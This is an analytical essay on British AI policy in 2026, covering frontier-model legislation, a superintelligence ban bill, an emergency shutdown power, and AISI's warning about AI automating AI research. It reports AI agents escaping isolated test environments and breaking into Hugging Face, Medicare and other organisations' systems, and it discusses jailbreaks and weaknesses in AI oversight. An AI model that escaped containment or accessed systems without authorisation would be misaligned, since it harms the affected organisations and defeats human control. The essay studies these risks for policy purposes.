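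In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, the press release on its report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that the present law falls mainly on those who use AI and not on those who design it. It also said that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. This is a good point about automated decisions, because an employee who approves 400 machine recommendations in a morning is probably not checking them.

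Under the committee's proposal, the oversight body would evaluate AI systems and AISI would test new models from the leading developers. Ministers would need to decide whether a general-purpose model went to both, and which body's judgement would prevail if they disagreed. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that a single regulator for every sector might lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare. A regulator for frontier models alone would avoid most of this difficulty, because it would examine the model and leave health regulators to oversee its use in hospitals.

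MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan for a regulator that could compel access to models and intervene when they cause harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute praised AISI's technical ability but thought AISI had too little connection to anyone who could act on its findings.

Lord Tarassenko took a quicker route by proposing amendments to a bill already before Parliament. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* traces them to events such as the July 2026 attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Stronger powers for AISI would help with testing, but they would also give it the enforcement role that the Tony Blair Institute thought would make it lose the companies' trust.

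### The case for a statute, premise by premise

The argument for binding rules can be set out as follows:

1. Some dangerous faults lie in the model itself, and only its developer can properly fix them.
2. Developers will not always fix those faults, or even reveal them, unless the law requires it.
3. A British law can change what they do.
4. Officials know enough to write duties that would reduce the danger.
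5. The benefits outweigh the costs to innovation and to Britain's access to AI.
6. Therefore Parliament should place binding duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

The claim about faults in the model is hard to dispute. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie gives the example of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The government can require each frontier company, which has the expertise, to make its model resistant, or it can require the same of thousands of customers who lack it. Ritchie, a Labour supporter who has co-written a book chapter on British AI regulation, compares this with car law, which covers both seatbelts and driving.

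A law on frontier models would still let existing regulators oversee how people use AI, as ministers prefer. According to Mondaq, the Information Commissioner's Office told the human rights committee that the privacy problems AI raised were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". That is reassuring about personal data, but it does not address the risk of a model that can hack into a power company.

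Whether developers need to be compelled is more debatable. They have fixed many of the problems AISI found, and a company has its own reasons to avoid a disaster. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warned in 2024 that competition to release more capable systems might not always serve the public. Ritchie quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thinks that when a company's change to its own rules matters so much, it is a "giant flashing sign" that the state should regulate. A voluntary system relies most on a company's restraint when a bad result would do that company the most harm.

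Binding rules could also make testing worse if companies that fear a fine show AISI less. To reduce this risk, Ritchie would keep the regulator separate from AISI and strictly limit what they could tell each other. AISI already keeps companies' secrets from the competition and communications regulators.

If strict limits stopped AISI from telling the regulator that a model was dangerous, the law would recreate the present system at greater expense. Parliament could let AISI keep routine findings confidential but require it to report any fault serious enough to justify delaying a launch. Companies would then know in advance which conversations could lead to enforcement. Ritchie adds that voluntary testing may already discourage openness, because a company that learns about a risk from AISI could later face a negligence claim for ignoring it.

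The Tony Blair Institute thought that merely delaying a model's release in the UK would do little for safety, since most development happens abroad. Ritchie replies that this depends on the harm. If a chatbot is too easily drawn into sexual conversations with children, Britain can protect British children by keeping it off the market, whatever the United States does. But keeping an American model off the British market would not keep out a virus that someone designed with it. Ritchie also expects a regulator to improve Britain's bargaining position, which is plausible only if companies want British customers more than they dislike British rules.

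Officials need little technical knowledge to make a company report incidents, but they need much more to license models on proof of safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2024 that AISI would not declare any system "safe", because it was not clear that existing tests could justify doing so. If the law made passing those tests a condition of sale, ministers would be assuring the public of more than the tests could show.

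Developers disagree about the costs. Meta and Microsoft told the human rights committee in February 2026 that they would welcome more consistent rules internationally, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. A company that sells the same model in many countries has good reason to want this, but waiting for every country to agree would delay any rules. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that national resilience did not require "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness".

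In a November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed principles for legislation that included risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. In Britain, these duties would mostly replace promises Anthropic has already made.

A broad law poses more risk to start-ups than a narrow one. Ludlam and colleagues report concern in the technology sector that excessive rules would stifle innovation, and point out that developers keep updating AI products, so there is never a final version. If every update needed fresh approval, a firm with eight employees could spend most of its time applying. The Tony Blair Institute would at first exempt developers with few resources. A narrow law might even help small firms. The accountancy firm in the government's example is liable for a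 fault it cannot see, and duties on the model's developer could at least require that developer to warn its customers.

Voluntary rules leave people without redress, as civil society groups rightly say, and a new Act would not solve that by itself. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, and they told the human rights committee that legal powers would achieve little without money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A regulator covering only frontier models would at least need fewer staff than one covering every use of AI.

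These points favour a short statute over licensing every powerful model or continuing to rely on promises. Parliament could require the largest developers to submit models before selling them in Britain, report serious incidents and near misses, and follow their own safety plans. It could also create a power to delay a British launch temporarily when AISI finds a serious fault. The risk of American retaliation is a reasonable objection, but ministers should raise it openly instead of suggesting that they are still working out whether these models are dangerous.

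### A small model copied from a large one

Even a short statute needs a definition that still works when models change. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's answers, makes this difficult. The smaller model is usually weaker overall but can come close to the original on the subjects covered in its training.

A hypothetical model has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and cost $150 million to train on 20 trillion tokens of text (words or parts of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10^26 in total, which is above both the European and the old American thresholds.

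Another company then trains a model with eight billion parameters on two trillion tokens generated by the large model. By the same rule, training takes about 10^23 operations, or a hundredth of the European threshold. Generating the text takes roughly another 4 × 10^24. Even if the law counts both, the total is less than half the threshold. At the same price per operation, the whole project would cost about $5 million.

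| Way of defining a covered model | Large model | Small copy |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | Covered | Not covered |
| Training cost above $100 million | Covered | Not covered |
| List of named companies | Covered | Covered only if a named company made it |
| Dangerous ability in a test | Covered if it fails the test | Covered if it fails, but somebody has to test it |
| Any model derived from a covered one | Covered | Covered, along with thousands of harmless models |

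If the small model keeps its teacher model's skill at finding software flaws, thresholds based on computing power and cost will exclude a model that the law is meant to cover. Including every derived model would solve this, but the rules would then also cover a museum that adapts a powerful model to answer visitors' questions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology recognised part of this problem in 2024, when it said that duties might eventually have to cover highly capable narrow systems too.

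The most workable approach is probably to use a model's size to decide who must test it, and its abilities to decide what happens next. Developers above the size threshold would have to assess how easily someone could copy a dangerous skill from their model, and watch for customers collecting enough answers to do so. Anyone who released a smaller model in Britain would have no routine duties, but a regulator could call in the model if there was evidence of a dangerous ability. The human rights committee's approach would also cover a small model that posed a high risk, since it does not depend on size.

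This would still fail against someone who distils an open-weight model at home and shares the result anonymously. The original developer cannot see the copying, and the regulator may not find out who did it. The Tony Blair Institute thought open release had done more good than harm by 2024 and wanted strong evidence before any restriction. By late 2026 AISI was finding that open-weight models caught up with closed ones at hacking within months, which strengthened the evidence for some restrictions. A law on developers can slow the spread of a dangerous ability but is unlikely to stop it.

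### Public opinion

Ritchie cites polls that show large majorities for regulation. In early 2025, 78% of the British public thought the government should regulate AI technologies. In December 2025, 89% wanted an independent AI regulator, a figure that Holmes attributes to research by the Ada Lovelace Institute. In 2026, 85% thought Britain needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, as did 79% of the group most hopeful about AI.

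The Ada Lovelace Institute also ran a survey with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. According to Mediafax, 88% of respondents supported a government power to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks. This is the most useful result for a minister because it concerns a specific power. It supports action against a finished product more clearly than it supports controls on how a company trains its models.

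The figures do not form a trend, because the questions covered different subjects. A person could want laws against fake sexual images, support an independent regulator and have no opinion about computing thresholds. Ritchie gives neither the full questions nor the number of people who answered them, so it is hard to tell how much small differences between the results matter. The Ada Lovelace Institute, like Ritchie, campaigns for stronger regulation. That is a reason to look closely at the wording of the questions, though it does not make the answers false.

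Few people would oppose the wording "safe and secure". As reported, none of these questions included a drawback, such as getting a new model three months later than Americans do, or losing it if its developer refused to submit it for testing. Ministers would learn much more about support for a frontier AI law from a poll that included such drawbacks, and the majority would probably be smaller. It might still be large, since Ritchie also reports a net favourability of +26 for independent regulators and −24 for AI companies.

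The polls also don't show that AI decides how people vote. Ritchie expects canvassers to hear about AI on the doorstep by 2029, but concedes that it was not yet the main topic there in 2026. A government can ignore an 85% majority for years if few of those people would change their vote over the issue, but ministers cannot fairly claim that the public has asked them to wait.

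## Bans on superintelligence and powers to shut systems down

Rules on testing and reporting assume that companies will keep building more powerful models. During 2026 some MPs and peers went further, proposing that Parliament prohibit superintelligence and that a minister be able to shut down a dangerous AI system, or the data centre running it, in an emergency. The government rejected both ideas in the same week of September.

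### The breaches of summer 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted the models had accessed four other public services. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a set-up mistake gave it internet access.

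Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June and reached non-public files. Australians learned of the breach in late September.

These incidents had different causes. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the company and the partner running its tests (Mondaq, 2026), whereas OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to contain them. Better checks might have prevented the first kind of failure. The second is closer to what people mean by losing control, though none of the breaches threatened a government's hold on power. Agents in AISI's own tests also took unauthorised actions that July.

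Supporters of a ban cite these incidents, but their proposals predate them. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the proposals, had drafted the ban by May, and the first shutdown clause was before the Commons by 3 June. The breaches mainly gave the proposals a larger audience.

### What Sobel's bill would prohibit

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September (UK Parliament, 2026). He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI had written the text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

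The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not depend on how intelligent the system is, and its list of authorities leaves out Parliament and the courts.

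Developing, deploying or operating such a system would be a crime. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also normally order the destruction of the model and the equipment used to build it.

Nobody can safely test whether a system is able to defeat the army, so a ban on the finished product would be very hard to enforce in time. The bill therefore also controls three kinds of "precursor":

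- **Resources.** Ministers would have to put computing power on the list. Designated suppliers would record who bought it, how much and for what purpose, and any supplier would have to report a suspected offence.
- **Skills.** These are hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data.
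- **Accelerants.** The main one is automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training other AI systems. Pursuing it would be a crime with the same penalties as building a superintelligence.

These controls would affect far more people than the ban itself. For example, a British security firm might train an agent to break into its clients' networks so that the firm can fix their weaknesses. The firm would be deliberately improving a precursor skill, which counts under the draft as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. Its engineers could in theory face life imprisonment for work that AISI's findings have made more urgent.

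The rule on automated research has the opposite fault, because it applies only if no person has approved the AI's aims, designs or methods before each important stage. For precursor skills, the draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but it has no such wording for approval of research. A company might therefore escape the rule by paying someone to approve every stage without reading the plans. MPs could correct this in committee, along with smaller errors such as a penalty clause that refers to the wrong subsection.

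The Home Secretary would enforce the law. An earlier call for a ban, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), had proposed that AISI do so. Inspectors could test a company's systems without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule.

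Finally, the government would have to seek a worldwide prohibition. It would host or co-host a ministerial meeting every six months and report to Parliament each year on its efforts. A court could perhaps decide whether ministers had met this duty, but it couldn't make other countries agree to a ban.

### Two cases that test the definition

Under the draft, a program that can only break into government networks could count as superintelligence. It meets the loose definition of an AI system because it adapts its attack as it goes. Disabling the Ministry of Defence for a month would make part of the government ineffective and seriously damage national security, so a program able to do that would be a superintelligence in law. Disabling the culture department for a day would probably not be serious enough, but the draft does not say how much of the government a system must be able to disable,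 or for how long.

The main objection to banning a program like this is that defenders need similar tools to find weaknesses before attackers do. The draft contains no exemption for security testing, and its prohibitions bind the Crown, so on a strict reading AISI would commit an offence by running the program on one of its own cyber ranges.

The other case is a model that outperforms human experts at almost everything and always obeys its operator. Under the draft, legality depends on what a system can do, so this model would be illegal if it could defeat the police on request, even though it is obedient. That is sensible, because an obedient model is only as safe as the person giving the orders, and someone might steal it. It is less clear whether a model that refuses such orders "can" carry them out. AISI's testers have found ways round the safeguards of the systems they examined, so a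 court might well decide that it can.

If the same model had extraordinary ability in medicine but no means of harming the state, it would probably be legal in Britain but would be illegal under the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress that month. The bill's definition of superintelligence covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across a broad enough range of abilities had become unacceptable.

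Sobel's definition is better suited to the danger of losing control, because a brilliant medical model is a problem only if it can do something people cannot stop. A court could apply the definition fairly only if it set a minimum scale of damage and exempted defensive testing.

The bill was due for second reading on Friday 13 November. There is no known report of a debate or vote that day. When time runs out at a Friday sitting, a single member can block any remaining bill by shouting "Object", so this bill, which the government opposed, probably got no further.

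### An emergency power in the cyber bill

The shutdown power began as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel proposed it in the Commons with 11 other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents. Under the text on UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), ministers could gain the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

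1. Something had compromised the security or operation of important computer networks.
2. An AI system in a data centre had caused this or contributed to it, with or without a person directing it.
3. The result was a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

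Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment, rehearse shutdowns and keep a secure line to the minister. The minister would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days.

This wording covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model that escaped from a company's test in a British data centre would meet neither condition, so the power might not apply to the kind of incident that brought the power to public attention.

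The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea in the Lords in September. He called the power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it damaged national infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Mondaq reports that the Lords proposals would cover data centres and AI systems and could extend to closing premises.

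Clement-Jones argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". He was right to say "clear", because the cyber bill already included a power to direct regulated companies in the interests of national security, and a minister told the Lords in July that larger data centres would be regulated as essential services, according to Westminster Brief. A minister could perhaps use that power to order a shutdown, but the courts might disagree, and it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

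The government rejected the proposal on 11 September, while peers were considering the bill in Grand Committee. Peers do not vote at that stage, and one objection can stop an amendment. Clement-Jones could bring the proposal back at report stage, but there is no published sign that peers have added it to the bill.

Government amendments to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, in a UK Parliament list dated 4 September 2026, would let ministers order an essential service to disable or stop using a supplier's product if it threatened national security, wherever the supplier was based. This would presumably allow a minister to make a power company disconnect an AI system, but it is less clear that it would apply to a model that a data centre only hosts for a customer.

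### How far British law can reach

In its statement of 11 September, the government said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). It added that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. It said companies were responsible for making their products safe, and that AISI and the cyber bill would help Britain prepare. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its headline from a blunter version of the same objection, about systems built in the United States.

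This is a strong argument against expecting a British ban to prevent superintelligence, but a poor one against the shutdown power. Clement-Jones wanted to stop a particular system during an emergency, not to turn off AI in general, and he could do that even if another company were building a similar system in California.

The table sets out where each measure would help.

| Danger | Shutdown power | British ban |
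|---|---|---|
| A released model in a British data centre disrupts the power grid | Helps, if officials notice in time | Helps only if the law had kept the model from being built or used |
| An unreleased model escapes from a test in Britain | Probably not, under the Commons wording | May help, by restricting the training of dangerous skills |
| An AI service run from abroad fails inside a British hospital | Little; ordering the hospital to disconnect would do more | Little |
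| Agents running abroad attack British systems | No | No |
| A company tries to build superintelligence in Britain | Only once an emergency has begun | Yes, unless the company moves |
| A company builds superintelligence in America or China | No | Only if the ban leads to a treaty |

The Medicare breach raises the same problem as the attacks from abroad, because an Australian shutdown power would have helped only if the agent was running on computers in Australia. A minister also can't shut down a system that nobody has noticed, and the breach became public three months after it happened.

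Shutting down a whole data centre could also do serious damage because the same building may hold patient records or run a bank's payments. The power to switch off one AI system is therefore more useful than the power to close the building. A shutdown power would not reduce Britain's dependence on other countries, a point made in the industry response that ITPro reported. If a hospital relies on a model running in the United States, the power to turn it off lies with an American company rather than a British minister.

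Supporters of the ban accept that it would not be enough by itself. ControlAI calls a domestic prohibition "a first step toward an international agreement", and Sobel wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to start negotiations. The draft bill says the treaty should allow members to pressure countries that stay out.

A country that has banned something at home has more credibility when it asks others to do the same. But Britain would give up much less than the United States, where most of the leading companies are. Donald Trump also told the UN in September that his country "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". The American bill would also direct the US government to seek international agreements, but it is unlikely to pass. By November both versions were with congressional committees, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause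 and superintelligence ban* (2026).

London-based Google DeepMind is the main exception to Britain's weak position. Sobel's bill would apply to it only if a substantial part of the work took place in the UK. The company could move that work to California, and Britain would then lose the jobs and expertise while the danger remained. The ban would come into force three months after royal assent, whatever other countries did. Parliament could instead delay it until the United States and China had accepted the same rule, which would show Britain's willingness to adopt a ban without driving the research abroad first.

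The shutdown power needs no such agreement. It would not stop a system built elsewhere from causing extinction, but it could limit a serious accident in Britain, and the main costs would be equipment and rehearsals. The government gave no good reason in its statement to reject a version limited to individual systems.

### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI wrote the ban, worked with Sobel on the shutdown clause and supported the Labour peer Lord Hunt. Hunt thanked the group when he opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Campaign groups often draft private members' bills, and ControlAI did not hide its role.

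Sobel says he has joined more than 125 parliamentarians who recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. These parliamentarians make up fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses. They also support "binding regulations on the most powerful AI", which need not include a ban.

A letter to Andy Burnham dated 11 September is a better measure of support for prohibition, because it asked him to back Sobel's bill and pursue an international agreement. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The signatories came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

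ControlAI has overstated at least one achievement. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the Commons clause "defines superintelligence" and could be the first law to do so. The clause mentions the term but doesn't define it. It calls for ministers to report on AI systems that can escape human oversight, "including systems described as" superintelligent. The clause also describes systems that act autonomously, a condition missing from the definition in ControlAI's own bill.

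Ministers were cautious from the start. In January, one minister told the Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether it was achievable (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Baroness Harding, a Conservative, suggested a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s, before many of the techniques existed. The minister would not speculate about future legislation (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). A week later another minister, Lord Leong, told peers that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament).

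*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that by September the government was saying Sobel's bill was not the "right approach" but that it was "exploring" narrower action on national security. Burnham later took up part of the letter's request by proposing to seek international safeguards through the G20.

Some AI company employees were more sympathetic. Two days before the government rejected the shutdown power, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the American ban, though the engineer stressed that he was not speaking for the company. Their employers have not endorsed it. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has described gradually raising limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques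 improve, which a permanent ban would rule out.

The specialist press mostly treated the bill as a way to get attention. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that MPs often use such bills to raise awareness. The shutdown clause attracted headlines about a "kill switch", including Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The phrase was memorable, but it suggested a single switch for all AI, the idea the government chose to reject.

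## Loss of human control as a stated government concern in 2026

On 30 November, Andy Burnham told MPs that AI might advance faster than people could control it and that governments urgently needed to agree on safeguards. He based the warning on a letter from AISI about companies using AI to build more AI. His government had rejected the ban and the shutdown power less than twelve weeks earlier.

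AISI had studied loss of control for years, but Labour ministers had rarely put it first. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Later in the speech, he said AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control".

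### Burnham's answers in September

On 9 September the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that he also said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make such a system pursue its developers' intended goals. He was responding to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives".

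Hubinger's percentage is a personal estimate. His remark about the lack of a plan is more useful to a government because it describes the state of research in his field at his company.

In the Commons the same day, the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the model Anthropic had withheld from AISI. Burnham replied in terms of national security. He added that giving the AI minister a seat at Cabinet had "lifted the level of the conversation" in government, and invited MPs of all parties to join the discussion. His answer fitted the question but did not address extinction or loss of control.

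Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, which he said should not ban innovation or scientific work. The Cabinet Office defended AISI's record and said that no country could tackle these risks alone. Burnham based his November proposal on that argument.

### AISI's evidence on AI building AI

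AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, dated their four-page letter 29 November, the day before the hearing. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind by then, so the letter probably put in writing advice he was already receiving. He asked AISI to publish it on the afternoon of the hearing.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the idea behind the letter to the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines. He said an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

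The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which accompanied the letter, distinguishes recursive self-improvement from the "AI R&D automation" that companies already do. AI agents write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments, and on some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Under recursive self-improvement, the process would be fully automated and nobody would need to intervene.

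According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the letter draws on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. The most striking figures are the companies' own:

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research tasks in which Claude did most of the work, under human supervision | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Anthropic |
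| Anthropic research work with substantial AI involvement | Not given | Over 90% | Anthropic |
| Work by AI agents that each OpenAI researcher manages per day | About half a working day | Nearly six working days | OpenAI |
| Value of OpenAI's agent use at the prices it charges customers | Not given | About twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares (September) | OpenAI |

AISI acknowledged that many of its statistics rested on developers' internal estimates. These estimates are good evidence that companies delegate far more work than they did at the start of the year, but weaker evidence of what the companies gain from it. An OpenAI researcher who manages nearly six days of agents' work in one day may discard most of it, and the prices OpenAI charges customers differ from what it pays to run its own agents. Anthropic had not recorded any case of a new model being developed entirely without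 people.

### From automated research to loss of control

Put as an argument, the letter has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems are doing a rapidly growing share of the work of building new AI systems.
2. If this continues, AI could start to improve much faster, perhaps as early as 2027, and might eventually improve itself without people.
3. People will not be able to check all this work, so companies will have to rely on other AI systems to do it.
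4. Safety techniques have serious limitations, and there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.
5. Therefore AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

The directors qualified the conclusion with the words "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", which Burnham read to MPs, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors said they did not know when AI development would speed up, or by how much. A shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data, or AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results could slow it down.

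The second premise is the weakest, because research does not speed up in proportion to the share of the work AI does. Suppose AI instantly finishes a share *p* of a project and people do the rest at their usual pace. The project then goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is only about 1.35 times as fast when *p* is 26%, twice as fast at 50%, and ten times at 90%. The largest gains come from automating the last few tasks, which may well be the hardest for AI, such as deciding what an ambiguous result means.

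Computing power sets another limit. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, removing all the human work would at most double the speed. AI might ease this limit by designing experiments that need fewer chips, but that is a further assumption.

The best available estimate of the actual effect comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to Salvaggio, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration, with "substantial uncertainty", to AI's help with writing code. That help therefore added roughly 0.8 years of progress at the old pace.

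Salvaggio is rightly wary of this estimate. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The company was also about to list its shares, at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. The estimate may still be right, but outsiders cannot check the most important part of the evidence.

Even a real doubling would not show that progress was about to accelerate without limit. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to build and cuts the time needed to build the next one by 20%, to 9.6 months. If every later generation also cuts the time by 20%, the intervals shrink towards zero and, in theory, an unlimited number of generations would fit into five years. If the percentage saved halves with each generation, the interval settles at just under eight months. The first improvement is the same in both cases, so a government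 could not tell from it which one it was in.

Researchers were already divided over this before the latest figures. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how far automation could go. It sets out the assumptions behind their views and the new evidence that could help resolve the disagreement.

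Results tracked over several generations of models would be especially useful. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his AI newsletter (*AI #197*) that OpenAI has published a record of its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI suggested such records could help people follow progress. They would be much more informative than the number of hours agents work, though outsiders would still need to check them.

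### Why partial automation is enough for concern

The letter's conclusion does not depend on recursive self-improvement. According to Inc. Russia, AISI also warned that partial automation is dangerous if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, because missed errors can affect the next generation of models.

Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a company's code each week, and 200 of them contain a serious fault. Engineers have time to read 1,000 changes, and an AI reviewer checks the rest. If the faults are evenly spread, the AI reviewer has to find 180 of them. If it catches 95%, nine get through each week, or more than 450 a year. A reviewer built on the same model as the agents might overlook the same faults they did and catch fewer.

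This could happen without a sudden acceleration or a system that tries to escape. It resembles the gradual route to losing control that British officials described in 2023. The damage might still be small, since most software faults do not affect whether people can control an AI system. AISI's argument is strongest for faults in the tools used to train models or monitor their behaviour.

AISI also has evidence of rapid progress that does not rely on the companies. Its research found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Shortening the doubling time from eight months to five raises yearly growth from almost threefold to more than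 fivefold.

These tests measure abilities, but the letter's conclusion compares abilities with oversight. To show that abilities are outrunning oversight, AISI would also need to measure oversight, for example by counting how many deliberately planted errors reviewers find in AI-written code. The claim about safety techniques is also cautious, since a lack of reliable evidence that they will work does not prove that they will fail. That lack is still a good reason to ask developers for the evidence before they build something much more powerful.

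Secrecy makes that harder. Companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. By the time AISI tests a model shortly before launch, the company could already have used it for months to help build its successor. A law that required testing only before sale would have the same gap.

### What Burnham told the Liaison Committee

Burnham told MPs that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". He said he did not want to be alarmist and that it was "not all doom", but he also spoke of a "tipping point", which was stronger than the conclusion he had read out. The Prime Minister's Office quoted him as saying the world was "approaching" it, while the Associated Press quoted him as saying, "We're at the tipping point." AISI's evidence supports the first version better, but even that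 version omits how uncertain AISI's directors were.

Rishi Sunak mentioned extinction in 2023. Burnham spoke of "significant harm" instead, and the account from his office does not mention extinction. He nevertheless expressed more concern than Sunak about the near future, presenting loss of control as a problem governments needed to deal with now.

His central principle was that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He proposed four guardrails to support it:

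- **Control.** AI should do what people want, and they should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers should tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks.** Outside experts should be able to examine how developers manage those risks.
- **Public benefit.** AI should serve science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

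Companies could start being transparent and allowing independent checks immediately. The guardrail on control requires a result, and AISI had just told the Prime Minister that it had no reliable evidence anyone could achieve that result with much more capable systems. If people must always keep control, it seems to follow that developers should not build those systems until somebody can show that people will. Burnham did not draw this conclusion, so his principle sounds stricter than his policy.

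The principle also doesn't specify how much control is enough. He wanted control "at every level" of AI development, which might rule out fully automated research. But the principle has the same loophole as Alex Sobel's bill, because a company could count a nominal approval as control. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, discussing the problem more generally, argued that strong pressures would push people to hand decisions to a superintelligence even if it shared their goals, and that saying a handover isn't planned is not a plan for avoiding one.

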